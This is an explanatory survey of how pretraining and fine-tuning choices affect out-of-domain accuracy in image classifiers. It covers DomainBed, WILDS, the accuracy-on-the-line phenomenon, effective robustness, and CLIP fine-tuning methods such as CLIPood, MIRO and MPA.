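# How Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Choices Determine Out-of-Domain Accuracy

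## What out-of-domain accuracy is and how it is measured

An image classifier learns from labeled examples, and researchers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. Out-of-domain accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples from a different source, such as tissue slides from another hospital, photographs from another camera, or drawings when the training set held only photographs. It is usually lower than accuracy on new examples from the original collection. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A ResNet-50 (a widely used image network with 50 layers) was trained first on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and then on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It correctly classified 98% of new CIFAR-10 pictures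 but only 82% of pictures from STL, a separate collection with almost the same ten classes. Its error rate was nine times higher on STL.

Here, CIFAR-10 is the source domain, which supplies the labeled training data, and STL is the target domain, a different domain used to test the model. In-domain (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new data from the source domain, which is 98% in this case. Out-of-domain (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from the target domain, which is 82%. Many papers write "out-of-distribution" instead, because a domain is formally a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Both accuracies average the same score over such pairs, but the pairs come from different distributions.

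The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all $n$ source examples and looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. This formula does not account for other domains. Domain generalization uses training data from several source domains and aims for a low loss on a target domain from which no data is available. Domain adaptation has the same aim but also uses unlabeled data from the target domain. Suppose a laboratory has labeled slides from three hospitals and wants a model for a fourth. It is doing adaptation if it has slides without diagnoses from the fourth hospital, and generalization if it has no slides from there.

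Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, without target data, each specialized algorithm relies on its own assumption of invariance, a property that holds across the source domains and may also hold in the target. CORAL pushes the features from every domain toward the same mean and covariance. IRM looks for features on which a single linear classifier is the best one in every domain at once. No one can check beforehand whether the assumption holds in the target.

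### Pretraining, fine-tuning and testing

The CIFAR-10 model went through three stages. In pretraining, the network learned from a large general dataset. In fine-tuning, training continued on labeled source data for the task. The model was then tested on the target domain with its weights fixed.

Kumar and colleagues write the model as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$. The backbone $g_B$, with weights $B$, contains nearly all the layers and turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The head $v$ is the final linear layer, which turns features into class scores. Pretraining produces the backbone weights $B_0$, and the head for the new task usually starts from random values. Linear probing keeps the backbone weights at $B_0$ and trains only the head. Full fine-tuning updates $v$ and $B$ together, with $B$ starting from $B_0$.

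Pretraining can make it unclear whether a target domain is unseen. The usual definition of domain generalization requires the target domain to differ from the source domains, but it does not explicitly cover pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) counts this omission among the defects of current practice. For example, if a team fine-tunes on photographs and tests on sketches, the definition treats sketches as an unseen domain even if the backbone's pretraining data contained many of them.

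### How CLIP learns and classifies

Some pretrained models can skip the second stage. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text, using 500,000 search queries to cover as many visual concepts as possible. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, which map their inputs to vectors in the same space.

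The model trains on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. A batch of four pairs has 16 possible image-text combinations, of which four are the original pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of those four and lowers that of the other 12. The objective treats each image as a classification problem in which the candidate answers are all the texts in the batch, does the same for each text with the images as candidates, and averages the two losses. The actual batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,768 candidate texts.

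This gives a classifier with no further training. To sort photographs of fruit, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a lemon", "a photo of a fig"), the text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) writes this as choosing the $j$ that maximizes $\langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle$, where $x$ is the image, $g$ is the image encoder, $h$ is the text encoder and $s_j$ is the caption of class $j$. Together, the caption vectors form a linear head like the one linear probing would train, but built without labeled images. A model used this way is called a zero-shot model. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled images.

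### The test sets

Three groups of test sets supply most of the evidence. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, hides one domain of a dataset, trains on the others, tests on the hidden one, and repeats this for every domain. On PACS, a dataset of objects in four visual styles, ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 97.8% when photographs were the hidden domain, 88.1% for art paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons, an average of 85.7%. Photographs were the easiest hidden domain, and they were the only one of the four styles that ImageNet pretraining had included in large numbers. The suite has five datasets besides two synthetic digit sets. The last column gives Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averages.

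| Dataset | Classes | Domains | ERM, hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 objects | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 5 objects | four older photo collections | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | 65 household and office objects | art, clip art, product shots, everyday photos | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 10 wildlife classes | four camera-trap locations | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | 345 objects | photos, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics, quick drawings | 41.2% |

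These numbers depend on how one picks the final model from many training runs. The usual rule picks the run with the best accuracy on held-out source data. An "oracle" rule instead uses labeled target data, which a real user would not have. It raised ERM's average accuracy over all seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%, and rival algorithms often differ by less than that.

The second group consists of alternative test sets for models that can classify images into ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so bad images probably don't explain why models do worse on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes, ImageNet-Sketch has sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects from 113 of the classes in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-A contains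 only natural images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) were dissatisfied with artificial shifts such as photo-to-cartoon, so in *WILDS* they assembled ten datasets with domains that practitioners encounter. These include Camelyon17, for detecting tumor in tissue patches from different hospitals; iWildCam, for identifying animals in photos from different camera traps; and FMoW, for classifying satellite images from different years and world regions. Others cover molecules, online comments, product reviews and Python code. Under ERM, average accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. FMoW's accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% in-domain and 32.3% out-of-domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal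 Domain Generalization?* (2026) still describes DomainBed and WILDS as foundational, and presents its own benchmark as their analogue for models that combine several kinds of input.

Koh and colleagues also noticed that such a gap can be misleading. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count in a photograph. A model trained on European fields and tested on North American ones might therefore do worse even if the change of continent itself did no harm. Where the data allow, the researchers keep the test set fixed and compare the ordinary model with one trained partly on target data. The FMoW figures above come from that comparison, but the Camelyon17 figures do not, so part of the Camelyon17 drop could in principle arise because the test hospital's images are harder to classify.

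### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its standard accuracy. The standard models fell almost exactly on a line, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. The line runs below the diagonal, so every model loses accuracy under the shift, by an amount that can be predicted from its standard accuracy.

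Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, repeated the exercise with more than 3,000 trained models and many more shifts. They put both axes on a probit scale, which stretches the region near 100% (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes about 2) and brings the points closer to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 against STL, the $R^2$ was 0.995 over 456 models. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of source data moved a model along the line but seldom off it. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks.

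Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a toy model. Two classes have their centers at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of size $\sigma$ around each. A linear classifier $\theta$ then has ID accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and its inverse is the probit. Let the shift shrink the centers by a factor $\alpha$, move them by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the noise by $\gamma$. Substituting gives

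$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ fixed in advance, so the last term nearly vanishes and leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Training only on source data keeps $\theta$ independent of $\Delta$, as the derivation requires. Pretraining data from elsewhere might contain information about $\Delta$, though, and a model that used it could land above the line.

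Pretraining sometimes changes the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. ImageNet-pretrained models that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW had higher ID and OOD accuracy than models trained from scratch, but stayed on the same line relating the two. On iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet's varied camera angles taught the models to tolerate changes in viewpoint, which matters for iWildCam's camera-trap photos but is of little use for FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

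The line also has exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. With plain Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line's $R^2$ was only 0.44. Using noise with the same covariance as the pictures raised it to 0.93, which is consistent with the toy model.

ID and OOD accuracy can even be negatively correlated. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, froze the backbones, and retrained the heads for one to ten passes through the data. Within most backbones, heads with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The effect was slight among ordinary ERM heads, visible in some plots only when enlarged, and much clearer once the team added heads trained to differ from one another. They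 found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets. Their explanation for why others had missed this is convincing, because the pattern disappeared when they pooled all the backbones and kept only the heads from the tenth pass. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features are enough to make the correlation negative.

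Two later papers argue that benchmarks can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail in the target domain. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a shift penalized this reliance, ID and OOD accuracy would not rise together, so a benchmark where they do is a poor test of robustness to spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for subsets of test sets where the relationship fails. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of the images. Searching for the worst subset tends to find a bad one, but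 the team checked the result on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. In PACS, such a subset contained only 6 to 8% of the images. The positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy therefore describes averages well on many test sets, but it may not hold for a particular group of images within them.

### Effective robustness

Because OOD accuracy mostly follows ID accuracy, a method can raise the first simply by raising the second. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

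$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the toy model) is the baseline function, the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that ID accuracy. They fit it to models trained only on the source data.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for models with 80% ID accuracy, and 74% for models with 90%. Model A scores 80% ID and 67% OOD, so its effective robustness is 7 points. Model B scores 90% ID and 74% OOD, so its effective robustness is zero. B is still the better choice for anyone who cares only about the target domain, because its OOD accuracy is higher.

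Taori and colleagues accordingly report a second quantity, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. The two measures can differ greatly. Training against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, gave models an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of neighboring video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them lost 8.5 points of accuracy on that test. Effective robustness also requires a reliable baseline to subtract, and Camelyon17 hardly has one because accuracies on it range from 50% to 95%.

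Research since 2020 supports the claim that pretraining sets the level of OOD accuracy and fine-tuning then preserves or lowers it. The pretraining data, network size and training objective matter more than algorithms designed for domain generalization, none of which beat plain ERM by more than a point on average in the first DomainBed study. Fine-tuning matters because updating all the weights often raises ID accuracy but lowers accuracy on the target domain. The claim about pretraining would be wrong if some specialized algorithm reliably added more OOD accuracy than a better backbone does. If models fine-tuned from the same backbone in different ways ended up with about the same OOD accuracy, the claim about fine-tuning would be wrong.

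## Strong pretraining compared with specialized domain generalization methods

Most domain generalization algorithms, including CORAL and IRM, keep ERM's loss and add a component that uses the domain labels. Like CORAL, DANN encourages similar features across source domains. It trains a small network to predict the domain from the features while training the backbone to make that prediction fail. Group DRO gives extra weight to the source domain with the largest loss, and Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains.

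Before 2020, researchers tested domain generalization algorithms on different datasets, with different backbones, and sometimes without a stated rule for choosing hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust). An algorithm could look better than empirical risk minimization (ERM) only because its developers had tuned it more thoroughly.

### Nine algorithms under one protocol

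Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM and eight other algorithms with the same procedure. For each algorithm and each hidden domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, trained a model with each, and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. They repeated the whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, because a lucky search can also make a method look best. In total they trained 45,900 networks. Averaged over the seven datasets, CORAL reached 67.2%, Mixup 67.1% and ERM 67.0%. The other six ranged from 66.8% down to 65.5% for group DRO.

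Differences on individual datasets were larger. Mixup beat ERM by 1.5 points on OfficeHome. MMD, another method that matches features across domains, beat ERM by about two points on TerraIncognita. On DomainNet, however, ERM scored 41.2%, while IRM scored 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%.

The same ERM runs also beat the best published results on four datasets, including by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 points on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the gains came from careful tuning, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes) and a ResNet-50 backbone, where most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18. If they are right, ERM had looked weak partly because it was tested with a smaller network. They do not rule out that other methods could beat ERM, since those methods might also improve with the same changes.

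One result, on Colored MNIST, favors the specialized methods. The dataset consists of handwritten digits whose color predicts the label, but in a way that changes between domains, which is the kind of problem IRM was designed for. With settings chosen on source data, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With settings chosen by the oracle rule, which uses labeled target data, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A plausible explanation is that models relying on color do well on held-out source data, so choosing settings on that data discards the runs in which IRM worked.

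### Changing the backbone instead

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, compared pretrained models using simple fine-tuning, with no robustness term in the loss. They trained each model on a single source domain, usually photographs, and tested it on the remaining domains of OfficeHome, DomainNet and CUB (200 bird species in photographs and paintings), and on new camera traps in iWildCam.

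With pretraining data fixed at ImageNet, a ResNet-50 averaged 45.6% accuracy over ten test settings. DeiT-S, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) of about the same size, averaged 49.5%. On bird paintings, DeiT-S beat the ResNet-50 by almost 16 points, but ConvNeXt-T, a modernized convolutional network, beat it by only 0.2. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images raised another ConvNeXt's accuracy on the same paintings by 19.8 points. Depth affected accuracy for plain vision transformers but made little difference to the other architectures, except on the birds.

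Kim and colleagues compared their best models with published domain adaptation methods. On OfficeHome, the best published method scored 72.8% with a ResNet-50, while a ConvNeXt-XL pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned only on photographs scored 83.5%. On DomainNet, the best published method scored 44.8% using several source domains and unlabeled target images, while a vision transformer pretrained on image-text pairs and fine-tuned only on photographs scored 50.3%.

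ConvNeXt-XL, which set the OfficeHome record, scored only 45.3% on DomainNet, half a point above the best published result. The transformer, which set the DomainNet record, scored 80.4% on OfficeHome. Choosing the best model for each benchmark after seeing the target scores makes the advantage of strong pretraining look more dependable than it is. Still, every large backbone beat the published methods on OfficeHome by at least seven points.

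Adaptation still helped with a stronger backbone. CDAN, a relative of DANN from 2018, raised ConvNeXt-XL from 83.5% to 89.5% on OfficeHome and from 45.3% to 51.2% on DomainNet. Replacing a ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-XL had already raised OfficeHome accuracy by 19 points. The ranking of the methods changed with the backbone. MDD, a newer method, was two points ahead of CDAN on OfficeHome with a ResNet-50 but three points behind it with ConvNeXt-XL. On DomainNet, MDD did worse than no adaptation.

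ConvNeXt-XL is both larger than a ResNet-50 and pretrained on more images, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. Training the same network with and without pretraining is a cleaner test, which Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They built shifts from datasets that record several attributes of each image. In one, nearly all the training squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, while in the test set every shape comes in every color. Other shifts make some attribute values rare in training or leave them out, and some combine two or three of these problems. They also used iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 from WILDS, and evaluated 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and all its specialized methods use a ResNet-18.

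| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained on ImageNet | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Plain vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
| Generic augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| IRM and two related methods | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
| Single-domain generalization methods | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
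| De-biasing methods | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |

Pretraining improved every model, by 13 to 29 points on the controlled shifts and 8 to 20 on the WILDS datasets. Among pretrained models, the specialized families did no better on average than a plain ResNet-18 on the controlled shifts, though some did better on WILDS. The best specialized method, ADA, which adds adversarially altered images to the training set, reached 69.7%, eight points above the plain network it started from. The plain vision transformer scored 70.9%, which is within the reported error of ADA's score. A ResNet-18 could therefore gain about as much from a good specialized method as from a switch to a better architecture, but only after pretraining, since ADA trained from scratch was slightly worse than the plain ResNet-18.

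Jeon and colleagues also tested seven models zero-shot, including CLIP and GPT-4o. These averaged 82.3% on the controlled shifts and 32.2% on the WILDS datasets. CLIP scored 50.0% on Camelyon17, which is chance level.

### Starting every method from the same CLIP model

Specialized methods might still differ when they all use a better backbone. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started every method from the same OpenCLIP vision transformer (OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP), trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They followed DomainBed's procedure on its five datasets of real images.

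The zero-shot model averaged 71.5% without any training on the task. Full fine-tuning with no constraint (ERM) lowered that to 65.5%, and CORAL lowered it to 65.0%. The best single method, CLIPood, reached 78.1%. It averages the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original ones and ties the outputs to CLIP's text encoder. An oracle trained on labeled images from all domains, including the target, reached 86.8%.

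Most of the accuracy still comes from pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a weight-averaging method, and it averaged 28.0%. The same method reaches 73.6% when it starts from CLIP. The two models also differ in architecture, but the 45-point gap is far larger than the differences between architectures that Kim and colleagues measured.

But a better pretrained model does little for ERM. DomainBed's ERM results for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 average 63.8% on these five datasets, so switching to a CLIP model added less than two points. On PACS, ERM accuracy went from 85.7% to 85.2% with the switch, although the zero-shot CLIP model scores 97.0%. The two studies differ in tuning and in details of the test split, so a difference of a point or two between them means little. The drop of almost 12 points on PACS, from zero-shot CLIP to CLIP trained with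 ERM, was measured within one study and is too large to dismiss this way.

### The alignment score

Teterwak and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models do better on target images that resemble their pretraining data. They found each test image's nearest neighbor among the 400 million pretraining images, but similarity to that neighbor predicted accuracy only weakly. On VLCS, the models were slightly less accurate on images with closer neighbors. Even a nearly identical pretraining image is of little use if its caption didn't mention the class.

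Their alternative measures how well the pretrained model already connects the image with its label. Let $f_I$ be the image encoder and $f_T$ the text encoder, both before fine-tuning, and let $T$ be the caption "A photo of a" followed by the correct class. The alignment score of image $I$ is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Alignment with the correct caption is related to zero-shot accuracy but differs from it. An image may score 0.25 with its correct caption and 0.27 with a wrong one, so the zero-shot model fails even though the alignment is fairly good. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose steeply with the alignment score, from nearly zero for the lowest scores to nearly perfect for the highest, and the pattern held for the other methods tested.

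They then split the test images into a well-aligned and a poorly aligned part at 0.21. They dropped images below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and the few above 0.4, because they often contained the class name as readable text. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Method | How it treats the CLIP model | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
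| Zero-shot | no training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CORAL | updates all weights, matches features across domains | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | updates all weights | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| LP-FT | trains the head first, then all weights | 66.3 | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| MPA | averages the weights over the course of training | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | penalizes features that drift from CLIP's | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
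| MIRO + MPA | both | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | averages with CLIP's weights, constrains outputs | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Oracle | trains on the target domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-aligned images and 57.1% on the poorly aligned ones. The oracle's accuracy also drops by 15 points, so not all of CLIPood's drop of almost 28 points is a failure to generalize. The distance to the oracle is a fairer measure, and it is 6 points on the well-aligned images and 19 on the poorly aligned ones. On the well-aligned images of OfficeHome and PACS, the best methods slightly beat the oracle.

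Teterwak and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat subjective". They chose it by looking at where accuracy starts to climb, so some of the accuracy gap between the two parts comes from how they split the data. The cleaning was also imperfect. On VLCS, it removed 12% of the images, although hand checks found that most images in the discarded score ranges had correct labels. On TerraIncognita, the team kept images scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, but 23% of the labels they checked in that range were wrong.

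A low alignment score may mean that pretraining taught the model too little about such an image, or that the image is hard for any model. Low-scoring images often show the object small or surrounded by other things, such as a car in front of historic buildings. DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without captions, also did much worse on the images that OpenCLIP aligned poorly (58.9% against 87.4% on OfficeHome, with MIRO and MPA combined). Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the similar web data behind both models, but the result would be the same if those images were hard for any model.

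The oracle's accuracy helps separate the two explanations. On DomainNet it falls from 81.6% on the well-aligned images to 48.8% on the others, so many of those images are probably hard or mislabeled. On TerraIncognita it falls only from 93.4% to 83.2%, so the poorly aligned images are learnable, but the pretrained model had not learned them.

### TerraIncognita, the outlier

On TerraIncognita's camera-trap images, the zero-shot model scored 33.2%, ERM 39.0%, CLIPood 58.5% and the oracle 92.4%. On the poorly aligned images, the zero-shot model scored 4.5%, CLIPood 19.9% and the oracle 83.2%.

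TerraIncognita has a large effect on the averages. Over the other four datasets, the zero-shot model averages 81%, ERM 72%, CLIPood 83% and the oracle 85%. CLIPood, the best method, is therefore only two points better than no fine-tuning and two points worse than training on the target. About three quarters of its advantage over the zero-shot model across all five datasets comes from TerraIncognita.

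CLIPood gained 25 points on a new camera location by training on images from the other locations, so it must have learned something from those images. This complicates Teterwak and colleagues' conclusion that current methods exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features from source data. A safer conclusion would be that the methods learn much less from source data than they could.

TerraIncognita is also where a generally stronger backbone helped ERM least. ERM scored 47.2% with a ResNet-50 in DomainBed and 39.0% with CLIP. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.0% with DeiT-S, although DeiT-S was better than a ResNet-50 on the paper's other three datasets.

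### Is ERM enough?

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies in which plain ERM proved "hard to beat", a finding people often shorten to "ERM is enough". The CLIP results support this in one respect. Matching features across source domains still adds almost nothing, since CORAL and ERM finish within half a point of each other when starting from CLIP, as they did from ResNet-50. But "ERM is enough" fails as a general recommendation, because fully fine-tuning CLIP with ERM's default settings produces a worse model on average than using CLIP without fine-tuning.

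Fine-tuning mostly reduces accuracy on images the zero-shot model already handled. Relative to that model, ERM lost 8 points on the well-aligned images and 1 on the poorly aligned ones. Even CLIPood lost a little accuracy on well-aligned images. Among the 8,621 in PACS, it corrected 70 of the zero-shot model's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones. Among the 1,065 poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

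The methods with the largest gains generally keep the model's weights, features or outputs close to where they started. LP-FT and MPA are exceptions. LP-FT is meant to protect pretrained features, but it beat ERM by less than a point here. MPA has no term that pulls the model back toward CLIP, and it gained eight points by averaging the weights along the training run.

ERM's 65.5% may be well below what it can reach with better tuning. Teterwak and colleagues used a default learning rate for ERM and the recommended settings for the other methods, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched 20 settings for every algorithm. A smaller learning rate would probably have preserved more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by Teterwak's group, in which a better-tuned ERM beat all the recent methods on DomainBed.

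ERM also does well when it trains only the head. Zhu and colleagues froze several recent backbones, trained a linear classifier on three PACS domains with ERM, and tested it on the fourth. With a large CLIP model this reached 98.6%, matching the specialized method PromptStyler on the same kind of model. Large versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn from images without captions, reached 96.1% and 95.4%. The small versions reached 87.6% and 91.7%, so both the model's size and its pretraining mattered. All these results exceed the 85.7% that DomainBed reported for a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. PACS is now too easy to be useful for comparing good methods, since a medium-sized CLIP model gets 97.0% without any training on PACS.

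A large pretrained model also outperformed specialized methods on video when the domains differed mainly in visual style. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports results on HAC, a set of clips in which humans, animals and cartoon figures perform the same seven actions. The best specialized method, trained on two of these groups and tested on the third using video and sound, averaged 71.0% accuracy. A large zero-shot CLIP model averaged 91.1%, close to the 92.8% of an oracle trained on the target domain.

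### Where specialized methods add accuracy

On the poorly aligned images, CLIPood and the combination of MIRO and MPA beat ERM by 10 points and the zero-shot model by 9. Pretraining helps least on these images, so an improvement there matters more than another point on PACS. CLIPood, the newest method, scored 57.1%, no better than the 57.2% from combining the older MIRO and MPA.

Nguyen and colleagues make the best recent case for a new algorithm. They argue that CORAL and similar methods constrain the model too much, because each additional source domain adds penalties for features that differ between domains, and an added penalty can only lower the best achievable value of the training objective. The model then discards features that are reliable in photographs and paintings but not in sketches. Their method, MESSI, sends each image through a weighted mixture of six small networks called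 experts, and each expert matches features only across the domains it mainly handles.

On four DomainBed datasets, ERM averaged 59.8% with a ResNet-50 and 61.9% with a DeiT-S backbone, while MESSI averaged 66.2% with DeiT-S. The algorithm therefore added 4.3 points here, and the change of backbone only 2.1. Part of the gain comes from the experts themselves. On PACS, ERM scored 86.2%, the mixture of experts without any matching 89.1%, and MESSI 90.9%. Matching across all domains lowered the mixture's score to 87.1%, which fits the argument about discarded features. Training MESSI took about 12 times as long as training ERM with a ResNet-50.

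DeiT-S is a modest upgrade, about the same size as a ResNet-50, so this result is weak evidence against the claim that backbones matter more than algorithms. CLIP is a better comparison. In Teterwak and colleagues' results, averaged over the same four datasets, zero-shot CLIP reaches 68.8% and CLIPood 76.8%, both above MESSI, but CLIP fine-tuned with ERM reaches only 62.4%, below MESSI. The claim therefore holds only when fine-tuning keeps most of what the backbone learned in pretraining.

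The multimodal benchmark shows a similar pattern outside ordinary photographs. It compares nine methods on 95 transfer tasks and trains 7,402 networks, with a search protocol modeled on DomainBed. On sentiment analysis from video, sound and text, the best specialized method beat ERM by one point, 66.6% to 65.6%. On motor fault diagnosis from vibration and sound, the best specialized method beat ERM by about eight points, 78.2% to 69.9%. The backbone for fault diagnosis is a four-layer network, so there is no large pretrained model to preserve.

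EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of first-person cooking videos, lies in between. ERM scored 59.8% with video and sound, and the best specialized method scored 64.9%. The strongest zero-shot model, a Qwen vision-language model with three billion weights, reached only 39.7%. General web pretraining evidently does not teach a model to distinguish fine-grained actions seen from the cook's viewpoint, and training on source data adds at least 20 points here.

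Zhu and colleagues point out that neither a better backbone nor ordinary ERM can help when the correct label depends on the domain. For example, two people may rate the same sentence differently, and if each person counts as a domain, no function of the sentence alone can be right for both. They argue that ERM is hard to beat on PACS because one classifier is correct in every domain, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch.

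Let $R_{pool}$ be the lowest possible error rate for a classifier that sees only the input, and $R_{DI}$ the lowest for one that also sees a description of the domain. Suppose that, given the input and the description, the most likely label is always more probable than the runner-up by at least $\gamma$. Suppose also that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input call for different labels with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then

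$$R_{pool} - R_{DI} \ge \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

With invented values of $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, a model that ignores the domain loses at least 10 points of accuracy, whatever its backbone. CORAL and IRM do not avoid this loss in accuracy, because they use domain labels in training but still predict from the input alone.

In a test on sentences that several annotators had rated for sentiment, ERM scored 49.1%, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. Adding a short profile of the annotator to the text raised ERM's score to 90.5%. On Amazon reviews, where each reviewer is a domain, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised ERM's score only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

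## How the amount and source of pretraining data affect robustness

Pretraining sets differ in the number, source and variety of their images, and in the labels or captions that come with them. Two studies seem to disagree about which of these properties makes a model robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) attributes nearly all of CLIP's robustness to the source of the images and almost none to their number. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen et al., 2023) concludes that the number of images matters most.

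Both teams measured effective robustness. Neither disputes that more pretraining data usually moves a model up the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but they disagree about what lifts a model above it.

### Ruling out explanations for CLIP's robustness

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang and colleagues listed five possible reasons for CLIP's smaller drop and tried to rule them out one by one: the size of the training set (400 million images), the distribution those images came from, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

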